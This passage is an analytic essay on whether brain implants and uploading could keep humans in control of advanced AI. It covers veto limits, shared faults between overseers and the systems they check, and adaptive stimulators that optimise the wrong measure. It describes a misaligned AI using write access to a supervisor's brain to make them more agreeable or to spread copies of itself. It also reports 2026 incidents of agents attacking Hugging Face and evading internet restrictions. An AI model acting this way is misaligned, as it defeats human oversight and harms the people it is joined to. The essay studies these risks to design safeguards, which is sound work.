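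Uploading could also help with safety research. If the first people to upload themselves were a trustworthy research team, and they ran at 100 times normal speed, they would do more than eight years of work each calendar month. They might then solve the safety problem before anyone else could catch up, without trading safety for speed. The survey adds that such a group could wield tremendous power, so the plan depends heavily on who its members are.

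Sotala and Yampolskiy nevertheless thought uploading would help only temporarily. Human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify, and changes that drastically improve one may be hard to find. Engineers have to be able to modify an AI system in order to develop it, so later systems would probably overtake uploads in every field. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that an uploaded mind could stay competitive only by turning into something very unlike a human. For a while, uploads would share some of the machines' advantages, such as speed and copying, which could make the first dangerous systems easier to control.

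Uploads could be redesigned faster than implants, but only after someone has built the first one, which nobody has done. Advanced AI could come first, because copying a brain may mean simulating it in fine detail, which takes a great deal of computing power, while AI designers can use whatever shortcuts they find.

### What a pause would change

Everything so far assumes that AI development continues. A complete pause of p months adds p months to every figure in the table, and a permanent pause would preserve any lead indefinitely. McConaghy's claim that there are no brakes is therefore central to his case, and events in 2026 have made it partly out of date.

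OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader, open-ended pause after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed a slowdown.

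These pauses show that companies can stop when they want to, but each was short, partial and limited to one company. Anthropic finished training one internal model between August and September and another between September and October, while the argument about slowing down was going on. Even if the whole industry had stopped for two weeks, AI whose capability doubles every four months would have ended up only about 8 per cent less capable than it would otherwise have been. Neuralink took more than 70 times as long as those two weeks to get from its first human operation to permission for a pivotal trial.

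A pause would have to last for years to help augmentation, and some forecasters doubt there is that much time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz is less alarmed about the date and puts the chance of an AI system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under half. He also warns against plans that work only if the crucial events come that soon and have no fallback if they take longer. Augmentation research makes sense as part of such a fallback because it might matter a good deal in 15 years, though it is useless against a danger that arrives next year.

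A long pause could also let augmented people put more of their extra ability into making AI safe, if it held back the dangerous research they would otherwise speed up too. The supplement takes roughly this position when it calls human augmentation a wonderful area of research but "no substitute" for a halt. The pause would have to come first, because no known form of augmentation would arrive soon enough to bring one about.

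## How to check whether the human directs the combined system

A pause would give augmentation time to develop, but that would protect people only if they still made the decisions once a machine was part of their thinking. If a man with a brain implant and a capable AI agent gets a great deal done, that doesn't show whether the agent carries out his plans or he approves the agent's. Bit rates and test scores don't show this either, because a combined system could do well on both while the person in it contributed nothing.

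### Three ways to divide the decisions

In the simplest arrangement, the AI carries out the human's commands. *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* reports a trial in which seven able-bodied men took a drink using a motorised frame around the right arm. A camera-guided program moved the arm to reach for the drink, grasp it, bring it to the mouth and back, and release it. The program began each step only when the wearer signalled, either through brain activity recorded at the scalp or by moving his eyes. The wearers needed about two seconds on average to start a step.

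Under approval, the AI proposes an action and the human accepts or rejects it. For example, the agent asks Arbaugh before each purchase. He can refuse any purchase, but he sees only the ones the agent proposes.

The most ambitious arrangement is merged thought, in which the person experiences the AI's output as their own thinking. A name, a plan or a preference for one option would come to mind, and the person could not tell whether the brain or the software had produced it. No existing device does this, and one that did would have to write information into brain areas whose data format nobody knows.

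| Arrangement | What the person decides | What the AI decides | Sign that the person is no longer in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | the goal, and when to start | how to reach the goal | instructions are so vague that the AI in effect picks the goal |
| Approval | yes or no | which options the person sees | the person approves almost everything, including bad proposals planted as a test |
| Merged thought | unclear | possibly the goal itself | the person claims ideas that the device's log attributes to the software |

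A system can move from one row to another without any change in its hardware. The wearer of Bashkansky's imagined headband would probably say she was giving commands, even though the model had inferred most of them from her vague annoyance.

A good test of who is in charge includes cases in which the AI, left alone, would do something other than what the person wants, because researchers learn little when the outcome would be the same either way. Before a session, the person privately writes down the outcome they want. Afterwards, the researchers count how often the outcome matches the note, then repeat the session with the same notes and a different AI model. If outcomes change with the person's wishes but hardly change with the model, the person is directing the system. For merged thought, the person has to write the note before anyone switches the device on, because the software might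 otherwise influence the wish itself.

### Musk's tertiary layer

Elon Musk envisions a merge in which people experience an AI's thinking as their own. Tim Urban interviewed him for *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 essay on Wait But Why. Urban describes the brain as having two layers, the limbic system, which produces urges such as hunger, and the cortex, which reasons. A brain interface connected to a personal AI system would add a third, digital layer. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and Musk expects them to say "I got it" in the same way when their AI solves a problem. If the person and the AI disagreed about a plan, it would feel to the person like their own indecision.

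Musk thinks a fast link between people and AI would make AI safer. If people communicate too slowly, he expects the AI to carry on without them, and he thinks it is more likely to turn on people the more separate it is from them. In his view, a fast link would make the AI part of its user, and billions of people with such links would share the power that AI brings, so no one person could easily dominate. When Urban pointed out that a computer would still think far faster than its user, Musk conceded that more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct".

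Something can feel like part of a person without serving that person. A smoker's craving, for example, is as much his own as any thought he has, but it works against his decision to quit smoking.

niplav objects to the comparison with the limbic system, which is not well described as an optimiser (a system that searches for the actions that best achieve a goal) that is cleverer than the cortex and has different goals. Nobody's hunger has ever outwitted them with a ten-year plan. The fact that people live comfortably with their urges is therefore poor evidence that they could live with a partner more capable than themselves.

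Musk's wording suggests a better version of the analogy. He says the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, so the AI would be the more intelligent layer serving a simpler one. People do spend much of their ingenuity on food, comfort and company. But the cortex and the limbic system share a body and die together, while an AI system in a data centre would outlive its user. The cortex can also override the limbic system, as when someone on a diet resists food.

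Urban is sympathetic to Musk, yet he couldn't keep the idea clear in his mind. One night it suddenly made sense to him that the AI would be him, but when he tried to explain this to a friend the next day, he confused them both. That makes it hard to test the tertiary layer as a whole, though researchers can test one part of it, which is whether people mistake software's work for their own.

### AI copilots

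Some brain-computer interfaces already include software that completes actions the user begins. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes one that records the brain's electrical activity through a cap. A decoder turns the signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm, while an AI copilot uses a camera to infer the user's goal and helps to steer.

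Four people tried it, three without motor impairment and one man paralysed from the waist down. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other they used the robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table. All four were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed man moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't complete the task without it. His cursor control was almost four times better with it, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). The bioengineer Eduardo Fernández comments there that this is a proof of concept with a single patient, and that the tasks did not imitate daily life.

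The gain is large and requires no surgery, but it doesn't show how much of the result the user directed. With only four blocks on the table, a copilot that received no brain signal might still put some of them in the right place. Researchers can measure this by feeding the copilot a recording from an earlier session instead of live signals. Only the improvement over that score when the signals are live can be credited to the user.

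The user can contribute little information and still direct the system, as long as the user chooses the target. Choosing one of eight targets takes only three bits, and the copilot can supply the rest of the movement. A stricter version of the experiment would ask participants to put a block somewhere the copilot would not predict, and check whether the arm goes there.

Asking users whether they feel in control is less reliable. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, and it can be mistaken. People sometimes believe they caused an event merely because it matched what they had just been thinking. A good copilot does what its user was about to do anyway, so the user could easily make this mistake.

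Users do notice some losses of control. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes systems in which a program takes over completely once it detects a particular brain state. A highly autonomous system can outperform direct user control, but users preferred more control. They could see the arm moving, though, whereas people can't see where a thought comes from. An experiment on the sense of agency should therefore include trials in which the software secretly overrides the user and picks another target. If people report the same degree of control on those trials, their reports are not evidence that they are in charge.

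### What chess players still add

Chess has the longest record of people and computers making decisions together. In "freestyle" tournaments, players could use any computer help, and people called these teams centaurs. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, claimed that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it was better than a very powerful machine alone. *The Rise and Fall*, a web page about these teams, calls this one of the most cited insights in discussions of working with AI. The human's job was usually to decide which program to trust when two recommended different moves, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

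University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* partly tests Kasparov's claim. It uses Stockfish 4, a chess program from 2013, to assess 850 performances by teams in the eight largest freestyle events, held between 2005 and 2008, and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. The humans probably added something, though less than Kasparov's claim suggests.

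The best evidence on what happened next comes from correspondence chess, in which players may think about a move for days and use computers freely. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes how he used to win by out-researching his opponents. In one game, a standard book and the chess engines of the time recommended castling, which leaves White a pawn ahead in a drawn endgame. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win. The engines had missed this move because its advantage lay too many moves ahead for them to detect. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with another new move, which he had thought of himself and then confirmed by computer.

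Stronger engines based on neural networks then removed most of these opportunities. Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). Excluding such forfeits, the other 120 games in the final produced one decisive result. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game. He took 37 moves to force his opponent to advance a pawn, then calculated that the next step in his plan would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, enough for a draw under the rules. The next championship ended in 2025 with ten joint winners.

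Draws don't prove that the humans are useless, since a game without mistakes ends in a draw whoever finds the moves. In an online discussion called *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player says they do, because people search opening books for errors that computers can't easily spot and know each engine's strengths and weaknesses. But Marginal Revolution reports that a program now also chooses between engines. Matches between a human-engine team and the same engines alone, with equal hardware and time, would give a clearer answer than draws do.

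Edwards had full authority over every move he played in the final, but he could no longer change the result by using it. A test of who directs a system has to check both whether the human has authority and whether using it can change the result.

### What 106 experiments found

Chess is narrower than most work that people share with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing text, and the participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

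The pooled results use Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive value means the human-AI team did better.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of humans and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where AI alone beat humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
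| The same, where humans alone beat AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people did better with AI help than without it, but the team did worse than the better of the two working alone. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In experiments on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In bird classification experiments with the same design and the same AI accuracy, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

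In more than 95 per cent of these systems, the human made the final decision, so the results mainly show how people perform as approvers. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence level made no significant difference. In three experiments, researchers assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. The average effect was positive (0.22) but far from statistically significant.

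AI systems have improved a great deal since June 2023, which presumably moves many tasks from the group where people are stronger into the group where the team loses. The results vary enormously between experiments, and the analysis leaves out any task that the person or the AI could not do alone, which may be where a team is most useful.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing the team with the human alone, rather than with the better of the human and the AI, makes sense where safety rules out full automation or where the AI's values differ from people's. If a misaligned system might do something terrible, keeping a person in charge could be well worth losing four percentage points of accuracy, but only if the person catches the terrible cases. Average accuracy on hotel reviews can't show whether they would.

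### The pressure to remove the slow half

A person who adds little to the result still takes time. If the human needs h minutes for their part of a task and the AI needs a minutes for its part, leaving the human out makes the work faster by this factor:

speed gained by removing the human = 1 + h/a

Suppose a lawyer spends ten minutes checking a contract that an AI system took 50 minutes to draft. Skipping her check would make the work 1.2 times as fast, which is hardly worth the risk. If the next system drafts the contract in five minutes, skipping the check would make the work 3 times as fast, and if a later one takes 30 seconds, 21 times as fast. An implant that let her check twice as fast would bring the 21 down to 11, but her employer would still have a strong reason to skip the check.

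A merged system would have the same problem. niplav notes that the AI limits what the pair can do while it is weaker than people, but the human becomes the bottleneck once the AI is stronger. The human would be slower, and a very capable system may also reason with concepts that no person uses, which would take further time to translate. A company that kept its people connected could then lose to one that let the machines run alone.

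Such pressure can begin early, as it did in the armed forces. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that in 2000 the US Congress told the military to make a third of its deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010. A later study by the Air Force's chief scientist found that reducing the need for manpower could cut costs the most. The Conversation applies the point to brain interfaces, where people might at first fill the gaps in what AI can do, but there may be less reason to include them at all as the technology improves.

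Hugo de Garis argues that the biological part of a hybrid would become negligible, but his argument concerns its share of computing power, which is a poor measure of control. A driver supplies almost none of a car's power and still decides where it goes, because an ordinary car has no goals of its own. De Garis's argument becomes much stronger if the machine part of the hybrid also forms goals. A misaligned AI system could then have its own reasons to remove the human from control, in addition to its owner's commercial reasons.

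Laws could counter the commercial pressure by requiring a human decision, as they already do for some medical and legal work. But such a rule would not guarantee that the person does anything useful, because an employer required to keep a lawyer could still give her only 20 seconds to review each contract.

### Brain signals as feedback

Some proposals would let people direct AI through their reactions to it, without deliberate commands. When people notice a mistake, their own or a machine's, the electrical activity at their scalp changes in a characteristic way within about half a second. Neuroscientists call this change an error-related potential. In laboratory experiments, researchers have used it to correct a robot's choice between two options and to improve simple controllers. The signal is weak, and software often misreads a single instance of it.

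An error signal of this kind could help a supervisor because it is fast and requires only reading brain activity. But the signal shows only that something was not as the person expected, so the system has to infer what was wrong.

A more ambitious proposal uses brain data to teach an AI system what people value. If scientists could locate the part of the brain that holds a person's values, the AI might use that part directly. niplav thinks this is unlikely to work because the brain probably doesn't clearly separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that people are often unaware of their own values, so even a perfect recording of what someone believes they want could be wrong about their values.

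Faster feedback would not settle what to reward. Suppose an assistant learns from its user's brain signals and shows him his bank balance every morning. The balance is low, and he winces. The assistant could reduce the wincing by helping him save money or, far more easily, by no longer showing him the balance. If the reward is the absence of wincing, both changes earn the same reward. Using more electrodes to measure the wince more accurately would not change that.

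Another difficulty, according to The Conversation, is that a machine connected to a brain would have to filter out fleeting thoughts and unconscious bias. An employer interviewing a candidate may feel a moment of dislike that he would be ashamed to act on. Unless he decides whether the machine should act on that reaction or on his later judgement, the engineers who build the filter will decide for him.

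People can already give considered feedback with a keyboard. A brain interface would mainly add many instant reactions, while considered judgements would remain slow and scarce. A system trained on both would learn mostly from the reactions unless engineers corrected for the imbalance.

### Whether a veto is enough

Defenders of human oversight can reply to the evidence from chess and the experiments that a person doesn't have to outthink the AI or keep up with it, as long as they can refuse what it proposes. This is the most attractive reply because a refusal takes only one bit, which any implant or mouse can deliver. It also matches how people control other experts, as when a patient who knows no surgery declines an operation.

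An important check is what the AI system does when the person does nothing. A system that acts only after the person approves is safer than one that acts unless the person objects, but it is also much slower. As the gap in speed between the person and the AI grows, waiting for approval holds the system back more, and it becomes more tempting to let the system act without it.

The veto also depends on the person's ability to recognise a bad proposal. If a supervisor catches 90 per cent of harmful proposals and the AI system makes 20 of them in a year, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent, assuming each is caught or missed independently. Catching 99 per cent would reduce that probability to 18 per cent. An implant that improved the supervisor's judgement that much would be very valuable, but one that only made their click faster would leave the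 probability at 88 per cent.

A careful supervisor will also refuse many good proposals. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and she wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones, she will make about 50 mistaken refusals and at most one correct one for every 1,000 proposals. The company's accounts will show the cost of the mistaken refusals but not the harm she prevented, so she will soon be under pressure to refuse less often.

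A veto also doesn't let people choose their direction. A person who can only refuse may reject ten plans and then, out of fatigue, accept an eleventh that isn't what they wanted. This hardly matters for the patient, because declining the operation leaves her where she was, but a society that depends on its AI systems for food and electricity can't realistically refuse every plan.

When a person's thoughts merge with the software's, the person loses almost all of the veto, because people rarely think of refusing an idea that seems to be their own. Engineers could restore the veto by marking everything the software produces, for example by delivering it in a distinctive inner voice. Urban says he kept imagining a voice like this, with the AI still seeming like an outsider he was talking to. Marking the software's output would make oversight possible, but it would also undo the union that Musk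 wants.

A veto is most useful when there are few proposals, the supervisor understands them, the AI waits for an answer, and doing nothing is safe. Augmentation could help the supervisor understand proposals, although no implant has yet done so. The other conditions depend on how engineers design the AI system and how much people rely on it.

### Whether the person survives the merge

All these checks assume that the person who enters the combined system still exists to direct it. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that merging with AI could end the existence of the person who tries it. Her argument applies to enhancements that replace large parts of the brain or outgrow it, not to an implant that moves a cursor.

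Many supporters of merging think of a person as a pattern, roughly the program that a brain runs, which could continue on other hardware. But radical enhancement changes the pattern, so they need to explain how much change a person can survive. Having the same pattern also can't be enough to make someone the same person. If a computer ran an exact copy of a woman's pattern while she was still alive, she and the copy would have different experiences from then on, and knowing that the copy was well would not comfort her about her own death. It is also unknown whether computer chips can support consciousness. If they can't, replacing her brain with chips piece by piece would leave something that talked and acted like her but felt nothing.

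Defenders of the extended-mind thesis would reply that when a man with a failing memory keeps addresses in a notebook, the notebook is part of his mind. He is still the same person after he buys a thicker notebook, and by the same reasoning an AI system could enlarge a person without replacing them.

This reply works well for additions that leave the brain intact. It is weaker for a tertiary layer, because the man wrote what is in his notebook, while an AI system would produce beliefs and plans that he never had. It doesn't address replacing the brain, since the man keeps his.

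Researchers could test whether the original person agrees with what the combined system does. They would disconnect the device for a few weeks and show its user an unlabelled list of decisions, some made with the device and some without. If she stood by both kinds about equally often, she would have reason to think that the system had been acting for her. The test would not show that she was still the same person. No experiment can decide what makes someone the same person, and a merged mind could use the old name without being that person. The test also requires a brain that works on its own after disconnection, so nobody could run it at the end of McConaghy's plan, when the biological brain is gone.

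## How to test for failures shared with AI

A person can survive merging with AI, direct the combined system and still get bad results, because the AI part can fail in the ways AI systems already fail. It may pursue a goal nobody chose, optimise a poor measure of what its user wants, misread its input or come under an attacker's control. These faults can affect the person's own thinking, and they matter most when the person's job is to catch the same faults in another AI system.

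### When the overseer has the same fault

Suppose an AI system fails in 5 per cent of cases and its human overseer misses 10 per cent of the failures. If the overseer's misses are unrelated to what caused the failures, failures go undetected in 0.5 per cent of all cases.

Now suppose the overseer gets an implant with an AI module that summarises the system's work and points out what looks wrong. Half of the system's failures come from a fault that the module shares, perhaps because both models learned the same mistake from shared training data. The overseer always misses these failures, which make up 2.5 per cent of all cases, and still misses a tenth of the others, which adds 0.25 per cent. In total, the overseer misses failures in 2.75 per cent of cases, 5.5 times as many as before, despite being just as careful. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that disables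 both a system and the safeguard meant to catch it.

The general formula is:

share of cases that get through = f × (c + (1 − c) × m)

Here f is the AI system's failure rate, c is the fraction of its failures that come from a shared fault, and m is the fraction of the remaining failures that the overseer misses. With f at 5 per cent, the results are:

| Failures from a shared fault | Overseer misses 10% of the rest | Overseer misses 1% of the rest |
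|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.95% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 2.75% | 2.53% |
| all | 5.00% | 5.00% |

Making an overseer ten times as careful cuts the failures that get through by 90 per cent if the module shares no faults with the system, but by only about 8 per cent if it shares half of the system's faults. Greater care therefore helps little until someone has dealt with the shared faults.

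An implant can make oversight worse even if it makes the overseer better at most of the job. Suppose an unaided overseer misses 20 per cent of a system's failures. With the module, the overseer misses only 10 per cent of the failures the module doesn't share with the system, but all of those it does. The overseer then misses more failures with the module than without it if the module shares more than about 11 per cent of them.

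To estimate c, researchers can give overseers known failures of the AI system, some with the module on and some with it off. The worrying errors are those that people usually catch without the module but miss with it. The average miss rate would not reveal them, because the module might help people catch a hundred trivial errors while making them miss three serious ones.

The usual safeguard is to build the module separately, with a different developer, training data and update schedule from the system it checks. A second model costs money and may be weaker than the best one available. The separation is never complete because developers train on much of the same public text, so c has to be measured even when the two suppliers work independently. Another safeguard is a reviewer with no module, who is slower but can't share faults that come from the module's software.

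### A misaligned AI system inside the link

An AI system confined to a computer can act on the world only through networks or by persuading people. niplav argues that write access to someone's nervous system would greatly weaken this confinement, because the system could hijack that person and use them to start more copies of itself, for example on larger computers or near factories. Engineers could restrict the access to a few bits and one small brain region, but niplav doubts that this would be enough because the brain does not divide neatly into modules. People have also had a long time to evolve resistance to manipulation by speech, but not to manipulation of their neurons.

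A full takeover of this kind would require knowledge of the brain that nobody has. Engineers can't yet produce a clear image by stimulating the visual cortex, let alone implant a plan elsewhere in the brain. An AI system might work out for itself how the brain encodes plans, but it would need a lot of practice on living brains. Cruder effects on mood and drive don't require this knowledge, and doctors already produce them with electrodes.

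*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes a danger closer to what current hardware could do. An AI model with direct access to neural activity, set to maximise speed or engagement, might learn to nudge its user's moods or choices in whatever direction raised the score. The user might not notice, because of what psychologists call choice blindness. People often don't notice when they get something they didn't choose, and then give sincere reasons for choosing it.

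Write access also changes the argument that a misaligned AI system has reason to sideline whoever can correct it. The system would have to deceive or bypass an ordinary supervisor, but if it can stimulate the supervisor's brain, the easiest way to remove the veto may be to make that person more agreeable. The supervisor would keep full authority and continue to approve the system's actions, but the approvals would no longer be evidence that those actions were acceptable.

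In 2026, OpenAI agents that weren't attached to a person exceeded their authority twice, once in the attack on Hugging Face and once when an agent got around its internet restrictions. These incidents show that capable agents sometimes cross limits their makers set, even when the company is watching for it. They don't show that an agent would work against a person it was joined to, and no AI system is known to have done anything similar through an implant.

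If it did happen, the supervisor's decisions would drift towards the AI system's proposals, and more so while the stimulation was on. Researchers could check by switching the stimulation on and off at random, without telling the supervisor or the people scoring the decisions. They would also need to record every pulse on separate hardware that the AI system can't alter.

The best safeguard is a read-only link. niplav accepts that this removes the takeover scenario, except that the AI system would still learn about human psychology faster. It could also manipulate the person through what it puts on the screen, as it can with anyone. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes current speech implants as already read-only, with no feedback by stimulation.

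How much users would lose under a read-only rule depends on what the device is for. The rule would ban artificial vision, memory prostheses and every other treatment that works by stimulation, which is far too much to ask of patients. A supervisor would lose very little, because a screen already delivers more information than a reader can use. Musk's tertiary layer could not work under the rule, because it has to put the AI's thoughts into the user's mind.

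### Stimulators that optimise the wrong measure

Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. The simplest stimulators deliver the same pulses all day. Adaptive ones measure something, such as a pattern of brain activity that accompanies the symptoms, and adjust the pulses to improve that measurement. The measurement is a proxy for how well the patient is doing, and software that optimises a proxy may find ways to improve it without helping the patient.

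Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calls this "neuroadaptive overfitting" and defines it with two conditions that have to hold together as the device adapts its assistance:

change in short-term performance > 0, while change in the user's lasting goal < 0

The researchers have to name the lasting goal beforehand, because otherwise they could always find something that got worse. The device must also have changed its behaviour in response to the user. A device that helps too much from the first day has a different fault, which engineers can correct once. In an adaptive device the fault grows with use, much as a chatbot trained on its users' approval can learn to flatter them. In Nagarajan's clearest example, a rehabilitation robot that helps a patient finish each arm movement can learn to do more and more of the work. The completion score then rises, but the patient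 makes less of the effort and fewer of the mistakes needed to relearn the movement.

Nagarajan presents no new data, and no published case is known in which an AI-driven stimulator went wrong in this way. The nearest evidence comes from patients who controlled the stimulation themselves. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She found that it also produced erotic sensations. According to the passage in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a lasting sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She continued despite several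 episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat.

Judging by her behaviour, this woman wanted more stimulation than almost any patient on record. An adaptive stimulator that measured benefit by a patient's demand would have increased the current while her life deteriorated.

Laboratory animals behave similarly. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that rats with electrodes in one reward pathway may press a lever for 24 hours or more, until they collapse. It also repeats an unpublished story about macaques that would not let go of the control at the end of a session. In that story, a mechanic at the air-force base where the experiment took place pulled the control away with a motor made for retracting an aircraft's landing gear.

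*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an early study of two patients, found that the patients stimulated some regions at a high rate for reasons other than a pleasant sensation. Software therefore can't assume that frequent pressing is a sign of pleasure.

Asking the patient is better, and doctors do. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness* describes how the neurologist Matthis Synofzik adjusted one man's stimulator after a battery change. He tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked the man at each one about his well-being, anxiety and inner tension. But the current alters the mood of the person answering. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience* reports interviews with 18 people who had received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Seven had experienced phases of unusually high mood and energy, which lasted about two days and usually followed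 an increase in voltage. Most enjoyed these phases and wished they had lasted longer, although two found them a bit too much. Software that maximised reported mood would have tried to make these phases permanent.

These cases are rare, and they show only that a brain signal, a lever press and a patient's own report can each fail to reflect how well the patient is doing. An adaptive device needs at least one measure that the stimulation can't easily inflate, such as whether the patient is sleeping, working and seeing friends, preferably judged by someone other than the patient.

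Nagarajan proposes a supervisory layer that sets how freely the device may act. The device acts quickly when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake, offers alternatives when confidence is low, and stops for confirmation or a doctor's review when a mistake could do harm. This is sensible, but the layer estimates the stakes from some of the same signals the device uses, so it could share the fault it is meant to catch. A fixed upper limit on the current, which neither the software nor the user can change, is cruder but safer, though it will deny some patients a setting that would have helped them.

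A physical off-switch that cuts power without using software protects against a device that fails to respond to commands. It would not have protected the woman with the thalamic electrode, because she could already stop the stimulation whenever she liked. At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, and soon afterwards demanded it back. If a device affects what its user wants, someone else may have to control a second switch, which gives that person power over the user's brain.

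### Words the user did not intend

Speech implants rely heavily on language models, which help reduce errors. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports results on a benchmark recorded from one participant trying to speak from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The best earlier system of the same type got 24.7 per cent of words wrong. A system that combined a pretrained decoder with a compact language model got 15.7 per cent wrong, and combining several such systems reduced the error rate to 10.2 per cent. The review also warns that a language model can pull the output towards probable text and away from what the user meant.

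A strong language model also makes a decoder's errors harder to recognise, because it can produce good sentences that the user never intended where a weak decoder would produce obvious gibberish. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) points out that listeners can often recover from a wrong sound, but that a plausible change of meaning can affect the user's safety and control. It recommends that researchers report these changes of meaning separately. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) lists names, negation and unusual expressions as places where the interface has to preserve an unlikely choice. Dropping the "not" from "do not delete the backup" gets only one word in five wrong, but it reverses the instruction.

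Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues provide the best record from everyday life in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026). A man with ALS used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, averaging 56 words per minute, and kept a full-time job. He rated all 183,060 sentences. Of these, 53.3 per cent came out exactly right, he corrected another 12.9 per cent, 26.1 per cent were mostly correct, and the remaining 7.7 per cent, or about 14,000 sentences, were wrong.

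He withheld the top rating for an error as small as a missing plural. He also often ran several sentences together, which made a perfect result less likely. In formal tests where he copied sentences from a screen, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of words right when he used his voice and 96.5 per cent when he mouthed them silently, although mouthing was faster. His sentences at home averaged almost 11 words, so if errors are independent, 96.5 per cent accuracy per word would leave a mistake in about one such sentence in three.

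Some of the mistakes are impossible for an observer to spot. One decoded sentence reads "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". The man rated it mostly correct, so at least part of it was wrong, and only he knew which part. He could correct the text because he saw it before it was sent and knew what he had tried to say.

When an implant user supervises AI, the most important message may be an unlikely one. Suppose a supervisor approves 999 of every 1,000 proposals, and the software uses this record to help decode her answers. She tries to say "refuse", and her brain signals fit "refuse" 100 times better than "approve". The software starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of "approve" and divides them by 100. That leaves odds of about ten to one that she approved, so it decodes her answer as "approve". This method is statistically correct and produces few errors overall, but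 nearly all of those errors will be lost refusals. A simple remedy is to send refusals through a separate control that doesn't involve a language model, such as a switch or a deliberate eye movement.

Brain interfaces can also mistake speech the user hears for the user's own. In *Don't put words in my mouth*, Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) recorded activity from the surface of the brain in five people being treated for epilepsy. They trained a decoder on syllables the participants spoke, then ran it on recordings made while the participants watched and heard a woman say the same syllables. On average, it classified 36.6 per cent of the heard syllables as the participant's own speech, with a range from 4 to 93 per cent. After the researchers corrected for differences between recording sessions, the average was still 21.1 per cent. If a supervisor using such a decoder heard an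 AI agent ask "shall I approve the payment?", the decoder might treat the words as the supervisor's own and approve the payment.

This fault looks fixable. In *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, two participants with paralysis of the vocal tract used a system trained partly on recordings of them reading and listening. It never activated falsely during long periods of listening, reading or mental imagery. Schippers and colleagues also found that software could distinguish hearing, speaking and rest about 92 per cent of the time. Neither experiment is large, but together they suggest that the false activations came from gaps in the training data.

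Drift is harder to eliminate. Fatigue, medication and a new way of trying to speak can change the signals, just as shifting electrodes do. The home system recalibrated itself continuously in the background, which is convenient but means that the user and decoder are both changing at once. *From Neurons to Conversation* warns that each can keep adjusting to the other's changes. Continuous recalibration also makes it hard to tell whether better text comes from clearer brain signals, a better decoder or a stronger language model. Replaying one brain recording with the language model switched on and off, as Nagarajan recommends, shows what the model contributed, since that part of the text appears only when the model is on.

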